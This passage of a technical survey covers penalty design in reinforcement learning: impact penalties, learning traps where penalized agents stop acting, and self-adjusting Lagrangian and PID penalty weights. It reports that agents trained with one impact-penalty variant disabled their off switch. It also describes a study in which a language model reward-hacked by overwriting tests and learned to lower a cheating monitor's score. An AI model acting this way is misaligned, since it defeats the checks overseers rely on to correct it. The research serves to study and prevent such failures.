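Under AUP, keeping the car on the road would incur a large penalty, because the AI can do far more with a working car than with a wrecked one. If the task reward didn't account for crashes and λ were large enough, the best policy would be to do nothing and crash. Turner and colleagues' advice to start with a large λ and lower it gradually is therefore unsuitable for a driver. Penalizing only losses of ability would let the AI steer freely, but they found that agents with this version of the penalty disabled their off switch.

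The simulations that detect delayed effects can also make a safe action look dangerous. The simulated agent only waits after its first action, so Lindner and colleagues object that a robot could simulate a jump but not its landing. The robot would then be penalized for a fall it would normally avoid, which raises the penalty for ordinary movement and narrows the range of useful penalty weights. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next, but the penalty would then change as the agent's policy changed, which could make learning harder.

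Designers could use a safer baseline, such as staying in lane, but Lindner and colleagues say that designing one requires expert knowledge, can take a long time and is not always feasible. They want the baseline to represent a safe policy, whereas Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the agent isn't held responsible for events it didn't cause. Waiting can serve both purposes for the cleaning robot, but the car crashes by default, so a safe baseline for it requires the designers to specify how to drive.

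## How penalties during training can stop exploration

An agent can also end up doing nothing even when a better policy exists. With a large enough penalty, an exact planner is often both safe and good at its task. But most agents learn by trial and error, so the penalties they receive during training affect what they try next, and therefore what they can learn.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove a guarantee that depends on this learning going well. In their method, a backup controller takes over whenever the learner proposes an action that is too much riskier than the backup's own. The learner then loses 1 point and its attempt counts as over, while ordinary steps earn between 0 and 1. The best policy under these rules never triggers the backup. If a learner comes within ε points of that policy's score, its task reward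 falls short of any other policy's by at most

2P/(1 − γ) + ε

where γ is the discount factor and P is the discounted probability that the other policy would have triggered the backup. With γ = 0.99, the most an agent can earn is 100 points. For a learner that has settled on doing nothing, ε may be close to 100, and the guarantee is then worthless. In the simulated robot tasks of Wagener and colleagues, the learner performed well, but nothing in the theorem ensures that it will.

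### Low estimates that nobody corrects

Many learners estimate how good each action is in each state and usually take the action with the highest estimate. After taking an action, they move its estimate part of the way toward the result, so they can correct an estimate only by taking that action again.

Suppose the delivery robot can either wait at the depot, which scores 0, or set out. Setting out scores 10 in 80 percent of cases and otherwise ends in a collision that scores −20, so it averages 4 points. The robot's estimate of this average starts at 0 and, after each trip, moves a tenth of the way toward that trip's score. The robot sets out unless the estimate is negative.

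A collision on the first trip lowers the estimate to −2. The robot then always waits, so it gets no new results from setting out and the estimate stays at −2. A collision on the second or third trip also makes the estimate negative. The chance of a collision within the first three trips is 49 percent, so about half of these robots stop setting out that early. After three successful deliveries the estimate is 2.7, and a single collision no longer stops the robot. Researchers call this lasting influence of early experience primacy bias.

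An estimate that is too high does less harm. The robot acts on it, gets disappointing results and lowers it.

Designers usually make an agent take a random action now and then. This is enough if one random action can reveal the mistake, as it would at the depot. It helps much less if the agent has to make five moves in a row that it estimates are worse than the alternatives. If the agent can move in four directions and picks at random 10 percent of the time, the chance of making those five moves is about one in 100 million.

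Neural networks can make the problem worse. A network uses the same weights to calculate its estimates for all states, so a penalty in one state also lowers the estimates for states that look similar. The agent may then avoid places it has never visited.

### An agent that paces near its starting point

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) found this problem in Island Navigation, a grid world where an agent has to cross an island without entering the water. The agent earns a reward only at the goal. If it enters the water, it receives a large penalty and the attempt ends. The researchers made four versions with different starting points, goals and water, and picked one at random for each attempt, because an agent could memorize a route across a single island. The agent saw an image of the whole grid and estimated the value of each move with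 a neural network.

The agent explored at first, but after some early penalties its estimates were low for safe cells as well as for cells beside the water. It then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the attempt ended after 100 steps. This was the closest it could come to standing still, because it had no action for staying put. The movement resembled the oscillation of a robot in a repulsive field, but the agent had no steering delay to make it overshoot.

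A second agent had the same rewards and penalties but also received the number of moves to the nearest water as input. It learned low values for cells next to the water and high values for cells three moves away, explored much more of the island, and found the best policy. Because the second agent learned to reach the goal with the same objective, the first agent was in a learning trap.

A constraint can have a similar effect. Mani and colleagues also trained a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn a pen, using constrained policy optimization (CPO), a method designed to keep the average cost below a limit at every update. Each drop had a cost of 1. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also became worse at turning it. At a limit of 0.01, which allows roughly one drop in 100 attempts, the hand learned nothing about the task and stopped moving.

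Mani and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, but the evidence is weaker than it is for the island. They don't show that any policy can turn the pen while dropping it as rarely as the constraint requires. If none can, holding still may be the best policy the constraint allows. They set the limit at 0.1 for their main experiments with the hand.

### Giving the learner information about danger

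The experimenters supplied the distance to the water on the island, but in their four main tasks the agent had to learn something similar. A second network used recent attempts to predict how many steps remained before the agent next incurred a cost. It gave probabilities for successive ranges of steps, up to 40 or 80 steps ahead, and the policy received these probabilities as an extra input.

Mani and colleagues added this input to four constrained learning methods, including one that adjusts its own penalty weight during training. On every task, each method then scored higher on average and had fewer failures or lower costs during training. The table gives the CPO results, averaged over five runs.

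| Task | Task score without the input | Task score with it | Failures or cost without the input | Failures or cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 drops | 4,797 drops |
| Driving in traffic | 8.8% success | 47% success | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 per 100 steps |
| Pressing buttons in order | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 per 100 steps |

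The runs varied a lot. The 47 percent for driving, for instance, has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. These gains don't prove that the original learners were trapped, because a forecast of danger could also help a learner that was merely slow. The forecast also misses accidents beyond its horizon. At the start of a long one-way track that ends in an accident, it would classify the agent as safe.

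A simpler remedy for primacy bias is to reset the network from time to time, so the agent loses its low estimates and explores again. When Mani and colleagues tried this on the island, the agent entered the water far more often during training and didn't perform much better. Those extra failures are tolerable in simulation but often not on a real robot.

### A penalty of 1,000 points

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*, Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023) trained agents with a much harsher penalty. In one task, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it without leaving the permitted stretch of track. In another, called Point-Reach, a ball had to reach a target without touching any of five obstacles. An agent lost 1,000 points for breaking either rule. Agents trained with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, learned to avoid the forbidden areas but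 didn't learn to do either task.

Daoudi and colleagues then gave the agent a scripted emergency controller. Whenever the cart strayed from the centre or the ball came near an obstacle, the controller pushed it back to safety, and the agent could adjust that push only within a set limit. The researchers scored each method by its average return over all of training, as a fraction of the best return any agent achieved.

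| Task | Standard learner | Emergency controller only, in danger areas | Controller with adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Point-Reach | −0.29 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

All three versions had the same rewards and penalties, so the standard learner did not fail because inaction was optimal. With a suitable limit on its adjustments, the guided agent never entered a forbidden area during training, so it could learn the task without first learning to avoid the track. The method requires someone who knows where the forbidden areas are and can write a controller that avoids them.

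A penalty of this size doesn't always trap a learner. In a third task, a point had to travel round a circle between two barriers. The standard learner learned to do this, though it entered the forbidden area along the way.

Daoudi and colleagues also tried a softer form of guidance, which penalized the agent's policy for departing from the emergency controller. The cart stayed within bounds when this penalty had a weight of 0.5, but went out of bounds at weights of 1, 2 and 5. The researchers suspect the success at 0.5 was luck.

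### Attempts scored against one another

Language-model agents often learn without value estimates. In group-relative training, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. The algorithm then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all the attempts have the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

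When the only reward is for success, this happens whenever every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Li and Shi analyse what a second signal adds. Suppose the score is R = O + βΦ, where O is the reward for the outcome, Φ scores the steps along the way, and β is a weight. The variance of the scores within a group is then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

If every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero and any learning must come from Φ. If Φ consists only of penalties, the model learns only which attempts incurred the fewest penalties.

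Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair a program. Attempt A works the longest and breaks three rules, B breaks two, C breaks one, and D stops immediately and breaks none. Success adds 1 point to an attempt's score, and each broken rule subtracts λ. The table shows how far each attempt's score is above or below the group's average.

| Attempt | All fail, λ = 0.1 | A succeeds, λ = 0.1 | A succeeds, λ = 0.5 |
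|---|---|---|---|
| A, three rules broken | −0.15 | +0.60 | 0 |
| B, two rules broken | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| C, one rule broken | +0.05 | −0.20 | 0 |
| D, stops immediately | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.50 |

When all four fail, training favours stopping immediately. When A succeeds and λ is small, training favours A despite its three violations. At λ = 0.5, the penalty for those violations exceeds the reward for success, so training again favours stopping immediately.

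Lowering λ helps in a group that contains a success, but it may do nothing when all the attempts fail, because many algorithms divide each difference by the group's standard deviation. In the first column, this division turns D's +0.15 into +1.34. Any positive λ would give the same result, since a smaller penalty shrinks the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor.

Groups in which every attempt fails are common early in training. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, a group of eight fails completely 66 percent of the time. If the penalty teaches the model to do less, its chance of success falls and these groups become more common. Once the model stops immediately on every attempt, all the scores are equal, so comparing them gives no training signal. The policy can stay there even if the best policy under the same objective would finish the task.

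### Penalties with and without a reward for success

Li and Shi tested penalties in several settings. They present their method as a way to train agents that make phone calls and deal with customer service on behalf of users. Li works at Pine AI, which has such an agent.

The three runs in which a penalty alone reduced success to zero trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems. The model lost points for every step the proof checker rejected and earned nothing for a finished proof.

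Another version combined this penalty with a credit for correct steps. Two of its three runs collapsed, while the third reached perfect success. All three had the same objective, under which a model that proves its theorems should receive plenty of credit and few penalties, so the two collapses look like learning traps. But three runs is a small sample, and Li and Shi found the results at this scale so noisy that they report only which versions survived, not by how much.

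The paper's best evidence that a penalty need not make an agent passive comes from TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. During training, a 4-billion-parameter model received a reward for success and a penalty for destructive commands, such as deleting a database. A comparison model received only the reward. The results are averages over five runs.

| | Reward only | Reward and penalty |
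|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in success is well within the variation between runs. The penalized agent did more work and less damage even though it failed about nine times out of ten, and a penalty is most likely to teach an agent to stop when it fails this often. But with success this low, the test can't show how much the penalty would harm the performance of an agent that usually succeeds. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test a more capable model.

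In a separate test on software repair, an 8-billion-parameter model solved almost none of its tasks with either kind of training. With only a reward for success, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With penalties and credits for its working habits, it took 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. Part of this increase came directly from the credits, which rewarded productive edits and running tests. Repeated errors and untested edits also became rarer, although the credits didn't reward that. The better habits didn't lead to more successful repairs.

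### Four rules for penalties

Li and Shi draw four rules from these experiments:

- Penalize specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid all unproductive steps by taking no steps.
- Keep the reward for success as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the action the agent should take instead.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes performs the desired action early in training, and that it can't earn the credit or avoid the penalty by a trick.

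Without the credits and a few demonstrations of correct behaviour, training no longer reliably produced agents that both succeeded and followed the rules.

The fourth rule matters because a reward can't reinforce an action that the agent never takes. In one test, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with this requirement in its instructions, and every method that relied only on rewards ended with a success rate of zero. After a single demonstration, the agent learned to complete the task every time, including on new examples.

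The choice of rules matters too. Li and Shi trained an agent to handle airline customers and penalized it for breaking general rules of good procedure, such as confirming before making a change. The easiest way to follow such a rule was to make no changes, and the agent stopped taking risky actions within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, didn't have this effect because a correct modification requires that step anyway. But agents trained with these rules did no better on average than an agent trained with only the reward for success. The rules excluded some wrong changes but didn't indicate which of the permitted changes a customer wanted.

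A language model can't easily take over checking the rules. In a customer-service test, Li and Shi had the model judge its own violations. It caught every one but raised false alarms in about 6 percent of cases. Agents trained on these judgments averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. Agents trained with a fixed program as the judge averaged 0.38 violations and completed the task 33 percent of the time, although success varied widely among the three runs.

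Another remedy is to reward partial progress, so that failed attempts differ in more than their penalties. On a set of file-handling tasks, the model learned nothing from 65 percent of training rounds when only success earned a reward. Rewarding each completed stage reduced this to 8 percent. This works only if some attempts get further than others. On a set of real software bugs, Li and Shi wanted to reward the model for each test its repair passed, but none of its 156 attempts passed any.

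### When several penalties add up

A model that writes text can fall back on text that seems safe. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a small model with half a billion parameters to write social-media posts about news articles. Each post usually received a reward between 0.1 and 0.8 points, with higher rewards for posts that resembled popular ones.

In Krishnan and Evans's first run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps of training. After about 100 steps, all eight posts in a group were identical and consisted of little more than the article's title and a link. They print two groups of scores, one from before the change and one from during it. Both average about 0.36, but the best score fell from 0.48 to 0.38.

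They suggest that the model learned to produce identical posts because these caused no further changes to its weights, but group-relative training doesn't reward avoiding weight changes. More likely, the plain format spread because it scored slightly above average or avoided penalties often enough. Once all eight posts were the same, their scores were too, so the model had no way to learn anything better.

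Krishnan and Evans responded with more penalties. A post could now lose points for copying the prompt, resembling other posts, repeating itself, containing suspicious patterns or being empty. Each penalty was between 0.1 and 0.3 points, but a post could incur several, and their total could exceed the points it earned. Despite the penalty for copying, the model began to copy its prompt, then the general instructions it received before every task, and then any familiar text.

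Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent and recommend that the largest possible total should not exceed half of a typical reward. They give 0.85 as the largest total both before and after the cut, but elsewhere put the earlier total at 2.8. Even 0.85 is more than half of their highest typical reward, so the reduced penalties still exceed their recommended limit. They also rewrote the instructions that the model had been copying and didn't run a controlled comparison, so it isn't clear which change helped. The case is still a plausible example of penalties that crowd out a reward.

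### Graded penalties, fixed penalties and discarded attempts

How a penalty varies from one attempt to the next also affects whether training stays stable. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems that it could also pass by overwriting the tests. A monitor scored each answer for signs of cheating, and the researchers used this score in three ways:

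- A graded penalty grew in proportion to the monitor's score.
- A thresholded penalty subtracted a fixed amount if the score was above a certain level.
- Screening removed the flagged attempts from training without penalizing them.

The graded penalty was the least stable at a high weight. When its weight was twice the reward for a correct answer, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40 percent of runs, having learned to produce them in a way that lowered the monitor's score. At this weight, a correct answer with a monitor score of 0.5 out of 1 would lose its entire reward.

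The variance formula suggests why a graded penalty is riskier than a threshold. A graded penalty gives nearly every attempt a slightly different score, so even when all the attempts fail, training pushes the model toward whatever the monitor penalizes least. With a threshold, most honest failures get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. This wastes computing time but doesn't push the model toward a worse policy.

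With a thresholded penalty, the model still solved far fewer problems than one trained on a version of the problems with no way to cheat. Compared with its performance before training, it solved slightly more problems when the monitor was another language model and slightly fewer when the monitor was a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. The penalty may not explain all of this gap, because in most of these runs the model kept cheating and so had little incentive to learn to program.

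After screening, the remaining attempts are scored only on the task reward, so an idle attempt can't score higher than one that solves the problem. But screening discourages the forbidden behaviour less than a penalty does, and in some runs the model still learned to cheat. When Wong and colleagues combined screening with a more sensitive monitor and easier questions in a medical chat task, performance was only about one percentage point lower than without a monitor.

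In Hao's preliminary runs with a robot arm, by contrast, training collapsed without a graded penalty. That penalty depended on the arm's actual distance from a pillar, so the arm could lower it only by moving away, whereas the programming model could lower its penalty by changing how its answers looked to the monitor.

### A penalty that widens exploration

Some penalties make agents explore more. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), Dupty, Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it away. Agents in ALFWorld often repeat a command that has just failed, or walk back and forth between the fridge and the microwave until they run out of steps. The researchers kept the reward for success and subtracted one fortieth of it whenever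 the agent received an observation it had already seen in the same attempt.

Two agents, one with the penalty and one without it, trained for 100 steps with otherwise identical settings. Both were then tested on the same 128 tasks in rooms neither had seen before.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a repeated observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different places visited per attempt | 4.87 | 6.88 |
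| Attempts in which the agent found the object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Invalid commands after the first, per attempt | 10.12 | 5.09 |

The penalized agent also completed more tasks, though only after it began to explore more widely. The comparison uses one training run per version, but the differences are large and were similar in familiar rooms.

The number of invalid commands fell because ALFWorld returns the same message for every invalid command. After the first one in an attempt, any other invalid command produces a repeated observation and incurs the penalty. The penalty therefore discourages invalid commands in general, including ones the agent hasn't tried.

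This penalty comes close to breaking the first rule of Li and Shi, because it punishes steps that reveal nothing new. But the agent didn't become passive, because inaction was penalized too. An attempt in ALFWorld continues until the agent succeeds or has used 50 steps, and the penalties for repeating one failed command the whole time add up to more than the reward for success. On the island of Mani and colleagues, the agent could pace between two cells without any penalty, while exploring led to the water. The size of the penalty may have helped too, since the penalty for a single repeated observation is small compared with the reward for finishing the task. Dupty and colleagues also used a different training algorithm, which learns value estimates rather than scoring attempts only against one another.

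Dupty and colleagues prove that an attempt with L observations, N of them different, incurs a total penalty of

c × (L − N)

where c is the penalty for each repetition. For attempts of a fixed length, the agent minimizes the penalty by seeing as many different things as possible. But if it could end the attempt after its first observation, L and N would both be 1 and the penalty would be zero. An agent that was free to quit could therefore fall into the same trap as one that loses points for destructive commands.

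WebShop, a simulated online store, offers a partial test because an agent can end an attempt early by buying any product. The agent that Dupty and colleagues trained there didn't quit early this way. Its attempts averaged 5.2 steps, compared with 5.5 for an agent they trained with a rival method, and it bought a suitable product 78.3 percent of the time, compared with a published 65.0 percent for that method. However, a hasty purchase usually forfeits the reward for success, and an agent that almost never succeeded would have much less to lose by quitting.

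## Penalty weights that adjust themselves, and why they oscillate

In most of the experiments so far, someone chose the penalty weight before training, and a poor choice made the agent reckless or useless. Designers often have a better idea of how much cost they can accept than of what λ should be, so they can state that limit and let an algorithm find the weight.

### From a limit to a weight

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second running total to an ordinary one. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the problem is to find the policy π that solves

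maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost and d the limit. The usual method subtracts λJ_C from the reward and updates λ, now a Lagrange multiplier, after each round of training:

new λ = max(0, λ + K_I (J_C − d))

The weight rises when the cost is above its limit and falls when the cost is below it. K_I sets how fast it moves.

Suppose the delivery robot is allowed to spend an average of 2 seconds per trip within a metre of people. The direct route puts it that close for 5 seconds and scores 8 − 5λ, while the back hallway keeps it farther away the whole time and scores 5. If λ starts at 0, the robot takes the direct route, and λ rises by 3K_I per trip until it passes 0.6. The robot then switches to the hallway, and λ falls by 2K_I per trip until the direct route scores higher again. In the long run the robot makes two direct trips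 for every three detours, which averages exactly 2 seconds per trip. A fixed weight can't produce this mixture, because the robot would take the same route every time, except at exactly 0.6, where it would have no preference.

A self-adjusting weight can also remove an optimum in which the agent does nothing. If someone locks the hallway and the robot stands still, its cost is zero, which is below the limit, so λ falls until a delivery is worth making. The robot ends up delivering two parcels in five, which an average limit permits. This doesn't work if the limit is zero, because the cost can never be below it and λ never falls. It also doesn't help a learner that has stopped trying anything except standing still.

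### A small case that oscillates

The delivery robot switches abruptly between two routes, but the weight can oscillate even when the policy changes smoothly. Suppose a learner has to minimize ½x² subject to x = 1. The penalized cost is ½x² + λ(x − 1). Because x has to equal 1 exactly, λ may go below zero, where it rewards the learner for raising x. The learner follows the slope, and λ grows in proportion to the error. With a prime for each derivative with respect to time,

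x′ = −x − λ

λ′ = α(x − 1)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + x′ + α(x − 1) = 0

A weight on a spring with some friction obeys the same equation. Both oscillate when α is above 1/4. At α = 1, a full swing takes about 7.3 units of time, and if x and λ both start at 0, x rises to 1.16 before falling.

The overshoot happens because λ is a sum of past errors. When x first reaches 1, the error is zero and λ stops changing, but by then λ has gone past −1, the value that would hold x at 1. So x keeps going, and λ starts to move back toward −1 only once x has passed 1. Raising α makes the swings faster, but they take just as long to die out.

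One remedy is to make λ respond to the present error as well as the accumulated one. This adds a term βx′ to the second equation, and the result is

x″ + (1 + β)x′ + α(x − 1) = 0

The extra term acts as friction. With β = 1, the oscillation at α = 1 disappears, and x approaches 1 without passing it.

### A controller for the penalty weight

John Platt and Alan Barr had analysed these oscillations in 1988. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized the usual update as an integral controller, a device that responds only to accumulated error. In one of their training runs, the weight lagged behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. Engineers usually fix such a controller by adding a proportional and a derivative term, which makes it a PID controller.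 Stooke and colleagues did the same for the weight:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, and I is the running total of Δ, with I kept at or above zero. ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost is falling, so this term can slow increases in cost but not decreases.

They tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals or press buttons and incurs a cost for touching hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged one with 12 joints, and the cost limits ranged from 25 to 200 per 1,000-step attempt. With the ordinary update, costs oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. In one task with the four-legged robot, a proportional term of 0.25 or 1 reduced most oscillations to the noise level when K_I was above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1.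 In all four tasks they examined this way, the proportional term reduced total violations as long as K_I was below 0.1.

A large K_I also removed the oscillations without a proportional term. In the small case, a larger α similarly reduces the overshoot of a learner that starts below its limit and then crosses it. If x passes 1 at a speed of 1, it peaks 0.55 above the limit at α = 1, but only 0.25 above it at α = 10. In Safety Gym, however, a K_I of 0.1 made the weight jump between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot earned less reward. A steady weight let it keep learning the task.

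The controller's settings depend on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, λ and all three gains must also be ten times as large for training to stay the same. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Training then looked almost the same whether they divided or multiplied the rewards by 10.

A proportional term can hold a learner at a compromise where no fixed weight would keep it. The dial that runs from timid to bold had such a compromise at π/6. At λ = 0.58 the penalized cost has a local maximum there, so a learner moves away from it. With the ordinary update, the swings around this point grow. Repeating the derivation for the dial shows that the point becomes stable once β is above about 1.54.

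### Why momentum makes it worse

Most neural networks train with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) prove that updating λ with ordinary momentum is equivalent to using a controller with a negative proportional term, which reduces damping. The weight keeps rising strongly when the violation is already shrinking, and rises too little when the violation is getting worse.

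Their own controller has a positive proportional term and can smooth the error it responds to. They tested it on an image classifier that could use at most 30 percent of the weights in each layer. With the ordinary update, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, which left permitted capacity unused, and accuracy on new images was 84.1 percent. With the controller, every layer ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy was 86.2 percent.

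A larger proportional term is not always better. When Sohrabi and colleagues raised it too far, the classifier approached the limit so slowly that it was still above the limit when training ended. In another task, where a classifier had to give different groups of people positive predictions at equal rates, the proportional term amplified noise in the measured violations until they smoothed the measurements. The ordinary update also performed well on that task and ended with similar violations.

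### Controllers from 2025 and 2026

*Constrained Optimization From a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization* (2025) chooses the weight so that the violation shrinks at a set rate. In the small case, this means λ = K(x − 1) − x, which turns the learner's equation into x′ = −K(x − 1). The weight doesn't accumulate past violations, so x doesn't overshoot. The method requires knowing how the learner will respond to λ, which is easy for this equation but much harder for a neural network that learns from noisy trials.

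Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, estimate the unknown part of that response during training and compensate for it. They also tighten the limit gradually, starting from the untrained agent's cost. The table gives the share of training in which the cost exceeded its final limit, for three learning algorithms on simulated driving tasks.

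| Algorithm and task | Ordinary update | PID | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, reaching goals | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, reaching goals | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, reaching goals | 75% | 73% | 71% |

If the limit stays fixed, their formula reduces to a PID controller whose gains adapt during training, so gradually tightening the limit probably accounts for much of the improvement. In a separate comparison on the goal task, violations took up 33 percent of training with the full method, 65 percent without the gradual limit, and 79 percent with PID. Even with the full method, the agent was over the limit for about a third of its training, which few people would accept from a real car.

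*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the mathematically best weight for a fixed policy, which is zero if the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value if it is above. The method replaces this jump with a smooth curve and computes λ from it after every batch of attempts, so there is no K_I to choose. The penalty switches on when the average cost plus a second average, weighted toward the most rewarding attempts, exceeds the limit. If every attempt has the same cost, that happens at half the limit. This gives early warning but can make the agent more cautious than the limit requires.

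They tested their method on HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees first-person images. In 6 of 18 settings, the agent earned more reward than the human baseline while keeping its average cost within the limit. In four of those, its cost was also lower than the human baseline's.

These controllers still need care when there are many weights to adjust. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID updates on a task with several constraints and found that only a narrow range of gains, such as a K_I of 0.001, kept the costs stable near their limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a network that assigns a separate weight to every state. The network's output can oscillate more than a single weight does, and it may penalize safe states because they resemble dangerous ones nearby.

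### Where the likeness to steering ends

CARMEL also overcorrected, and it drove steadily only if the steepness of the field times the distance it covered before responding was below 1. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for their method. For small problems and with a bonus for randomness, it converges if the policy's sensitivity to the weight times the weight's sensitivity to the policy is below 1.

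But the small case oscillates even though it has no delay. The learner responds to λ at once, and λ starts to change as soon as there is an error. The lag comes from adding up errors over time. Lowering α to 1/4 therefore stops the oscillation but slows the response, whereas steering more gently didn't help CARMEL. Real learners also have a delay, because they need many attempts to adapt to a new weight, and this makes the oscillation worse.

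Another difference is that CARMEL swerved as it drove, while a learner's policy swings from one round of training to the next. If the designers then freeze the policy, the deployed agent doesn't oscillate, but it may still be too reckless or too timid, depending on when training stopped. If an agent trains in the real world, every swing has real consequences.

Unlike CARMEL's swerves, the delivery robot's swings are useful, because it meets its limit only if its weight keeps crossing 0.6.

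### Goals that need a changing weight

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. A guard robot can go from its base to room 1 or room 2, and in either room it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Flipping a coin at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

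Suppose the designers instead give the robot 1 point per step at the base, λ₁ per step in room 1 and λ₂ per step in room 2. These weights are bonuses for required behaviour, but the mathematics is the same as for penalties.

- If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two rooms.
- If either weight is above 1, the robot moves into the room with the larger weight and never leaves.
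- If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns 1 point per step, so the robot has no reason to prefer the right one.

No fixed weights produce the required policy. Even so, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) had already shown that the penalized problem can match the constrained one, unlike in the case of the dial. Every choice of weights gives an upper limit on the reward a policy can earn under the constraint. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these limits and the best reward that a permitted policy earns.

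For the delivery robot with the hallway open, the upper limit is 2λ plus the score of the better route. This limit is lowest at λ = 0.6, where it equals 6.2. Two direct trips and three detours average 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2, so there is no gap between the limit and this average.

Paternain and colleagues prove that this holds in general if rewards are bounded and some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. Their proof describes each policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and for any weighted average of two policies' shares, some policy has exactly those shares. The problem is therefore a linear program when written in terms of shares, so it has no duality gap, even though it isn't convex when written in terms of policies. The dial had a gap because the robot had to pick a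 single setting. If the robot could choose full boldness on half its trips and full timidity on the rest, its average closeness would be 0.5, as required, and its average delay would fall from 0.87 to 0.5.

So the right weights exist, and for the guard robot they are both 1. They give the correct value of the best permitted policy, but they don't make it the only policy that maximizes the penalized objective.

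Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making λ part of the state. During training, the agent sees many different weights alongside the ordinary state and learns the best behaviour for each, which any standard learning algorithm can do. During use, the weight for each room continues to change every few steps, rising if the robot has spent too little time there and falling if it has spent too much. The weight in effect records how much more time the robot needs to spend in that room, and the policy uses it to choose each action.

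They prove that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability 1, and that moving the weights slowly enough brings the reward as close to the best possible as the designer likes. The proof assumes that the agent has learned the best behaviour for every weight. In their simulation of the guard robot, the policy kept switching between always leaving room 1 and always staying there. Neither behaviour is acceptable alone, but by switching between them the robot spent exactly a third of its time in the room. In a larger test with four regions to watch, all 100 runs met the requirements.

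An ordinary learner, which doesn't see λ and adjusts its policy as the weight changes, also met the requirement on average, but much more slowly. The weight for room 1 passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about round 390,000 because the learner had to relearn what to do, whereas an agent that has λ in its state can switch at once. The weight kept rising during the delay, which made the next swing larger.

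The guard robot's problem depends on an exact tie, which a small bonus for random choices would break. With both weights at 1, this bonus is greatest when the robot flips a fair coin at every step, which is the required policy. In other problems, the ordinary weight update comes close enough to the best policy without a bonus. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a producer that chooses between clean and dirty energy under a carbon budget. The best policy chooses at random in one state. A learner with the ordinary weight update found a policy without randomness that stayed within the budget. Its weight settled near 1.40 with little overshoot, compared with an ideal value of 1.20.

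### Adjusting the weight while the agent works

The AUP-style penalty of Overman and Bayati also has a weight that changes during use, after the language-model agent has finished training. At every step the agent scores its possible actions and takes the one with the highest value of

score − λ × difference

where the difference is the gap between the weaker reviewing models' judgments of the action and of the cautious default. The system then observes how much harm the action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates the weight:

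new λ = λ + η (harm − target)

The target is the average harm that the designers will accept, and η sets the speed.

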